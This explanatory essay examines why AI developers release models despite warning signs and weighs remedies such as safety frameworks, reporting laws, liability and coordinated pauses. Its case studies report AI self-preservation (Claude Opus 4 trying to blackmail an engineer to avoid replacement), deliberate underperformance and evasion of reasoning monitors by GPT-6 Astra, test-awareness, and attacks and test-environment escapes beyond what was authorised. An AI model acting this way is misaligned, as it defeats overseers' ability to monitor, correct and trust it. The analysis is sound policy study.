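Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an example of a hasty release. Microsoft opened it to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and within days it had insulted some users, threatened others and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. On 17 February the company capped conversations at five exchanges, saying that very long chats could confuse the model.

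The previous November, a user in an Indian trial had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which turned out to be Bing's internal name. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Concern about commercial timing is also documented in this case. The *New York Times* obtained an email in which a Microsoft executive called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

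The executive was arguably right by Microsoft's own standards. The cap on conversations worked well enough, and Bing passed 100 million daily users in March. Microsoft also took attention from Google, as it had wanted to.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented Bing. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken almost two decades earlier. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent on 8 February, after the error came to light. The US market fell about 1.1 percent that day, so if Alphabet's β was 1.2, its abnormal return was about −6.4 percent.

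Google had not yet released Bard when Alphabet's share price fell, although people often cite the fall as a penalty for a rushed release. The public couldn't use Bard until 21 March. Investors had seen one wrong answer in an advertisement, just after a confident presentation by Google's main rival. They may have marked Alphabet down as much for falling behind as for carelessness, and a company that drew that conclusion would hurry its releases.

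Some Google employees objected to Bard between its advertisement and its release. Bloomberg reported that one employee, in an internal message seen by nearly 7,000 colleagues, called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. According to the *New York Times*, two employees who reviewed products for risk recommended against the release, and their director, Jen Gennai, edited their assessment to play down the dangers. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

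The share price did not fall comparably after the March release, although staff had given a much clearer warning about the chatbot than anyone had about the advertisement. Management had shown its urgency by declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, but its reason for choosing March is not on record. Google was trailing the leaders in early 2023, and Jackson wrote in 2026 that companies in that position have huge incentives to push through safety concerns.

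### Two launches in 2024

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began generating historically implausible images of people, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't accounted for requests where that made no sense. On 22 February, three weeks after launching image generation, the company stopped the chatbot from generating images of people, and it began to restore that ability only in late August.

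Nobody has documented a warning that Google ignored. Sergey Brin, one of its founders, said the company had "messed up", mostly by not testing thoroughly. A reasonable guess is that testing was thin because Google felt pressure to catch up with OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell about 4.4 percent on the Monday after the suspension, a far larger loss than followed most of the recalls in the earlier studies. That was two trading days later, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

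GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 had a documented deadline but no known defect. According to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the date, and the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. One person involved told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process".

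OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish, but that they didn't want to do it that way again. That week was only part of the testing, since outside testers had worked with unfinished versions for months. It was still important because it covered the tests that OpenAI's new safety framework had introduced to catch the worst dangers.

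In April, the team sensibly agreed with OpenAI's leaders that the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had already been through the tests, if the new one's results were alarming. Such a fallback makes a delay less damaging, as did the cheaper model OpenAI had ready when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

Jan Leike, who had led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, so he can't have been describing GPT-4o's final tests, but his remark suggests that the company had also rushed safety work before May.

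The tests found nothing that stopped the launch, and the kind of catastrophe they were looking for did not follow. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. Some of the lawsuits filed in 2025 allege that it shortened the tests to get ahead of Google, but that motive has not been proven. If a court accepts the argument, the week saved in 2024 could become expensive years later, even though the harm in those cases is different from anything the shortened tests covered.

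### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the contrast with GPT-4, which testers had for six months before its 2023 release, and a current tester's complaint that the company should be growing more cautious. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links the report to wider fears of an AI race.

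OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made its tests more efficient. When Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation can speed up the search for problems that somebody has already thought of, since a test that takes an expert a week may take a program an hour, and thousands of runs can go on at once. It is less help in finding problems nobody has anticipated. The *Financial Times* also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. Testers with five days would have missed them unless they already knew what to look for. The automated tests for the GPT-4o update ran properly but did not detect its flattery because none of them measured it.

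An interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that outside testers once had about five weeks with a model before its launch, but by July 2026 they sometimes had only five days. The interviewee blamed the race to release models.

Developers also released several models in 2025 without a safety report. Google, which had promised such reports for important models, launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental and had already been tested for safety. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but at first outsiders couldn't see the results.

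This meant that nobody outside the companies could tell whether there had been a warning sign, and customers had no bad result to react to. It does not prove that a company ignored one. The companies drew some criticism from researchers and politicians, which was a small penalty for silence compared with the worked example, in which a documented anomaly tripled the developer's share of the harm.

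### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a long list of known problems and its reasons for going ahead. The most serious problem concerned monitoring. Models like Astra write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

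OpenAI warned that if later models showed the same decline, it would soon have much less confidence in catching many kinds of misbehaviour. It released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave. It also extended its monitoring to all work for outside customers in which the model uses tools. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners would get access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

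The evidence on behaviour came from OpenAI and two outside organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tester | What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Attacks on a planted, forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
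| OpenAI | Unintended outcomes in simulated office work, before extra instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Apollo Research | Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI | Full attacks on outside software projects in simulated hacking tests | 6% | 29% |

The first four rows favour Astra, and the differences are too large to be chance. But Apollo had only three days with the model and didn't regard its own result as substantial evidence, because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. A model may behave well only because it has identified a possible test. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote this in about half of Apollo's samples. In OpenAI's planted-target test, Astra also reasoned at length about whether the task was meant to be impossible.

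AISI found evidence against OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra had become better at staying within the limits of a task. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open. Astra often targeted software projects unrelated to the exercise. In the scenarios most likely to provoke this, adding a line stating that anything not listed was off limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

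Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI's coding tasks came from its staff's ordinary work, whereas AISI looked for behaviour under frustration and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, which would probably have stopped much of it. The effect of the extra line also suggests that customers can reduce the danger with little effort by writing careful instructions. But they don't always do so, and a safeguard that usually works is less reassuring when the model is this capable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberate way in.

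OpenAI saw this sign before the release. AISI published its full report on 28 September, but it had done the testing earlier, and the system card included some of its findings on launch day. The card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs. These figures probably come from an earlier version of the test, since AISI made its simulation more realistic for the final report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that most readers would have seen that day, describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope and omits AISI's findings. The comparison with older models, the most awkward part for OpenAI, appeared 25 days after launch.

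The system card mentions no deadline, so any commercial reason for the timing can only be inferred. Apollo's three-day window is consistent with OpenAI being in a hurry but doesn't prove it.

The penalty was mostly political. Six days after the launch, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI appeared to put performance and profit first. He asked why the company had deployed a model it knew was better at evading oversight, only weeks after its agents had hacked other firms, and cited the episode to argue for mandatory independent audits. Fortune (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's own researchers had also warned that Astra was harder to monitor. AISI's full report came out the same day as news of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, so any customers who left OpenAI that week could have been reacting to either.

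One of the recorded problems later occurred in practice. In November, OpenAI found that Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research tasks and that its monitors had mostly missed it, according to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Releases that turned out well

Releasing a model despite warning signs does not always lead to disaster. One example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic thought this was mostly because the model readily followed harmful instructions, a problem the company had largely corrected with further training. But in an artificial test where an engineer was about to replace the finished model, it usually tried to blackmail the engineer.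 Anthropic described all this in the system card, added stronger safeguards against misuse, and released the model. A month later, the company reported that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The table sets this release beside the others.

| Release | Sign seen beforehand? | Commercial timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Yes, a trial user's complaint and a reported warning from OpenAI | Documented in an email | Bad press, while use grew |
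| Bard advertisement, February 2023 | None known | Inferred | Alphabet −7.7% in a day |
| Bard, March 2023 | Yes, staff objections | General urgency documented, date inferred | Little |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | None known | Inferred | Months without the feature, Alphabet −4.4% in a day |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | None known, but rushed tests | Launch date documented, motive alleged | Bad press, later lawsuits |
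| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, but vague | No evidence | Withdrawal, with a possible share in later lawsuits |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | No evidence | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Inferred | A senator's letter and public criticism |

Share prices fell only in the two cases where no one is known to have raised an alarm. Both involved Alphabet, the only developer in these cases whose main product, search, was threatened by AI. Both mistakes were easy to spot and share. Investors have much less to react to when the danger is subtler and staff have described it in an internal document, at least until someone leaks it.

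Eight cases can't show how often a warning comes true, and they aren't a fair sample. Journalists look for overruled testers after a release has gone wrong, but rarely after one that went well. Opus 4 is on the list because Anthropic chose to publish its testers' findings. There are probably many more releases that someone objected to and that turned out to be harmless, and each of those outcomes would make the next objection look a little weaker.

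Similar warning signs appeared in OpenAI's internal tests, when no launch was at stake and no customer was waiting for the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report, which found that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that, from outside, the breach looked like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". NASA's engineers had grown used to damaged seals in much the same way, a process known as the normalization of deviance.

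## What could make it cheaper to stop, or costlier to ignore a warning?

A developer stops sooner if a delay costs it less, or if it expects to bear more of the harm from a bad release. Agreements among rivals and protection from impatient shareholders can reduce D, the cost of delay. Liability, fines and reporting duties can raise s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, partly by making it more likely that somebody finds out. Written safety rules instead settle the decision before anyone knows what stopping will cost.

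### Rules written in advance

NASA fixes its launch commit criteria months before a countdown, so they stay the same when calling off the launch becomes expensive. Safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent in AI. The table compares OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes who approves what at Anthropic.

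| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must it stop? | Before release if a model of "high" capability lacks safeguards, and during development if capability is "critical" | No fixed trigger since February 2026 | Before general release if a model at a "critical capability level" lacks an adequate safety case |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
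| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes, on conditions | Yes, but if the case for going ahead leans heavily on rivals' risks, the board and an outside trust must approve it | Yes, adoption may depend on what others do |

None of these is as firm as a temperature limit, though OpenAI's comes closest. Its framework required staff to halt development of a "critical" model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might be critical, it stopped some internal work with the model.

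Anthropic's rule used to be the strictest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

It was never quite clear whether Anthropic's old policy promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. From 2024, it let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without such safeguards. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still disagreed about what the company had meant.

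Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following it too.

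A clause about rivals makes sense for help that users can get elsewhere, but hardly any for a defect peculiar to one product. If a rival's model already gives the same help to somebody building a biological weapon, holding back a second one prevents little. But the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra was a fault in that model, and no rival's release would have made the model safer for OpenAI's customers.

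Anthropic also admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that the model is safe, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Challenger engineers needed. But it gives a manager under pressure much more room to justify a release than a numerical limit would.

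A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, roughly one a month. Many of the changes may have been minor, but temperature limits would do little to constrain a rocket launch team that could revise them that often. A developer could bind itself a little more tightly by applying any looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train.

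Written rules played only a small part in the halts of 2026. Anthropic stopped training for several weeks in the summer, months after dropping its promise to do so. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. Its framework sets no capability threshold for deception, although the company had promised in 2025 to treat it as a reason to block a launch.

### Owners who can't force a release

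Shareholders who dislike a halt can sell their shares or try to replace the directors, but Anthropic's structure makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to do the latter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. A separate entity owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

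Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In the formula, they may count the whole harm, L, not just the company's share. But Delaware law doesn't say how much weight they must give it, and only shareholders with a large enough holding, not the people harmed, can sue over the balance they strike. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and wants a second document covering the harms to everyone else.

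Anthropic warned investors that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. It said it decides on each release case by case, after its own testers have examined what the model could do for cyberattackers. Shareholders who have read this have little ground to complain of a broken promise, as Apple's shareholders did over Siri. The warning may also reduce the fall in the share price when a halt comes, because investors will already have allowed for some delays.

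But elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

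The argument for insulating directors is that they could then let the share price fall, which is by far the largest potential cost of a halt. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and it had about $131 billion in cash before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count. If a 90-day delay cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or just over 1 percent of that cash. In other industries, a company's shares usually fall 5 percent when a product is late. At Anthropic's valuation on its first trading day, a fall of that size would have cost its owners about $88 billion.

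But founders and employees are owners too. A founder with 1 percent of the company would lose about $880 million on paper from a fall of that size. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Most of the loss would therefore fall on the causes they support, though they may mind it just as much.

In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff together can overrule the trust, so it offers the least protection when most people inside the company want to go ahead with a release.

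In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that had full legal control of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, at a time when many hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Although the dispute wasn't about halting a release, a board that tried to halt one against the staff's wishes could face the same revolt.

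Founder control has not made other companies noticeably cautious either. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so no outside shareholder could have forced Google to release Bard in March 2023, but Google still did so over the objections of its own reviewers. Founder control doesn't stop customers from leaving or rivals from getting ahead.

Outsiders can do little if Anthropic's arrangements fail. Sharma notes that investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of votes, have held them for a year and keep them throughout the case.

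Sharma's most practical suggestion is that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before a board approves a launch, including which computing bills continue, what customers are owed and what happens to staff pay. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A company that keeps cash in reserve, avoids promising exact dates and negotiates flexible contracts has a smaller D before any anomaly appears.

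OpenAI put off its share sale in 2026 and is still private. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says a listing is expected in 2027. While OpenAI is private, it has no public share price that could fall when it halts a release, but it still has to raise money. A planned listing also gives managers a reason to want a strong model on sale by a certain date.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a more direct safeguard when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, the business's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, which goes further than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. However, the committee would still need the staff's support after using its power, a weakness that the events of 2023 exposed.

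### Duties to report

Makers of cars and consumer goods must tell a regulator about a dangerous defect soon after finding it. Newer laws require something similar of AI developers.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | Safety defects | 5 working days after determining that a defect exists | More than $130 million for a related series of violations |
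| Consumer goods, United States | Signs of a substantial hazard | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | $17.15 million for a related series |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
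| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

Judging by older industries, small fines don't seem to achieve much. General Motors paid $35 million for reporting its ignition switch defect late, which was the legal maximum at the time but less than 0.1 percent of the company's value. Congress tripled the maximum in 2015.

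Prosecuting managers may be a stronger threat than fining the company, because a company can pay a fine out of revenue but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally. In 2023 a jury convicted two Gree USA executives of failing to report a defect in the company's dehumidifiers, which had caught fire. They were the first individuals convicted in the United States under the law that requires such reports.

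Under the consumer rule, the regulator also treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so skipping an obvious test is no excuse. Applying that principle to AI would remove much of the incentive not to test.

AI laws are newer. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws. The laws have inherited some of the frameworks' gaps.

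Most of the reporting duties cover incidents, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually has only an anomaly. Under California's law, a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical incident, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The law therefore probably would not have required OpenAI to report the test results that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

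New York's legislature tried to go further with a bill, passed in June 2025, that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Europe's code of practice does contain a halt clause. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to proceed only if they judge the most serious risks acceptable. Each company makes that judgement itself but must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

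Some fines would affect the decision far more than others. In the worked example, the developer saved about $126 million by releasing a model despite the anomaly. A $1 million fine would offset less than a hundredth of that saving. A fine of 3 percent of a year's sales would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a chance of little more than 6 percent of paying it would make halting cheaper.

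California's law may do more to deter companies from ignoring warnings. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own halt rule also breaks the law. But that legal risk gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to firm ones, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gave a reason other than legal risk.

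Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that someone finds out about an ignored warning. Most of what the public knows about the objections to Bard and the hurried tests of GPT-4o came from employees. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But a tester who gets one odd result in 2,000 runs may not be sure that it qualifies, and would risk their career by reporting it if it didn't.

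### Liability

Lawsuits make the developer bear more of the harm, provided that victims can trace the harm to a model and the developer can pay. Amodei wants any new federal AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that companies remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. He doesn't think lawsuits are enough by themselves, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

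Reasonable care is a negligence standard, so it leaves the incentive not to test in place. Strict liability would remove it.

By 9 December 2026, European Union member states must apply a directive that makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. A producer can generally still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that missed a discoverable defect because it didn't test can't use this defence. However, the directive covers only harm to individuals, so a business whose network an AI agent damages would need another legal basis for a claim.

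Liability is least effective for the largest disasters. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even a company worth $1.75 trillion might be unable to pay, because most of that value rests on expected profits, and a catastrophe caused by its own model would wipe out many of them before the first victim reached court.

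### Letting a public body decide

If a government agency decided whether to release a model, the decision-maker would not have to weigh lost sales or a falling share price. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or public release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk.

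Anthropic's position has changed. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. An ambiguous test result would rarely meet that standard. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing no bill. About six weeks later, Amodei proposed the broader power, through a defined administrative process, and wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

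The agency would face the same unclear evidence as the developer. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that contested judgement calls will be unavoidable given the state of the science. Lifland still supports giving an agency this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The drug regulator's bunched approvals suggest that even an agency with no share price can hurry to meet a deadline, so the AI agency's rules would need to allow extensions.

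Political misuse is a further danger. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, the federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models on 12 June 2026, when they were already in use rather than awaiting release. Nolan describes a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. A district court found the government's actions retaliatory, although an appeals panel later upheld the designation. Officials who could block any release could use that power against a company in a similar dispute, which is a good reason for Amodei's insistence on a defined process.

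### Slowing down together

If rivals have to wait too, a developer that stops doesn't lose customers to them. In the worked example, this would remove the $150 million of revenue that moved to a competitor from the cost of delay, and lower the developer's threshold for stopping from 25 percent to 6.25 percent.

But users would lose more, because nobody would be selling a better model in the meantime. If users' losses rose from $30 million to $300 million, society's threshold would rise from 1 percent to about 4.4 percent. The anomaly in that example meant a 9.2 percent chance of a serious defect, so the developer would now stop, and society would still want it to.

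Developers have another reason to care about each other's safety, because a serious incident with any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its investors of this. But each company bears only part of the damage that its own failure would do to the industry, so this shared interest alone doesn't make any of them careful enough.

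Amodei's most specific proposal is to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, significantly more capable model to improve their future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Developers could still sell the model during that time, so the rule would cost them little immediate revenue, and faults could emerge before the model helped build its successor. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

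Lifland has estimated how long such measures would delay an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
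| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining one AI model puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A modest rule that applies to every AI model would therefore slow progress more than one conspicuous delay, and people would be less likely to suspect it of being a publicity stunt.

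OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that each company would adopt for itself, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. A company would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which developers rarely disclose. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

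Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Rivals will keep to a limit only if they believe the others are doing the same, so somebody has to check. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply.

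It matters who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors would copy the arrangement that worked badly. The problem may be worse in AI, because auditors can't measure a model's honesty with an instrument as they can measure emissions.

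Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and courts do not readily accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

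Regulators have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. When rivals agree not to race, they can also be agreeing not to improve safety. Companies that adopt similar limits independently, as Pachocki suggests, run less legal risk, but any of them can drop its limit on its own. A government-imposed limit would avoid both problems.

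Critics also object that a slowdown protects the leading companies. A rule that held every developer at its current capabilities would do so. Amodei's waiting period would protect them less, because it would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company catching up with existing models might not have to wait. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators could be a heavier burden than the wait, since their cost matters more to a small company. In its own policy, Anthropic asks regulators to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

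A waiting period would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this loss seriously but argues that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger. His argument depends on companies using the time for safety, because a waiting period spent preparing the next model would delay the benefits and reduce the danger very little.

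The hardest objection to answer is that an American rule doesn't bind Chinese developers. If the American lead were six months, a waiting period that delayed American companies by two months would use up a third of it. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down, and Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate with China.

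After a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help one country warn the other about an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country's companies develop AI.
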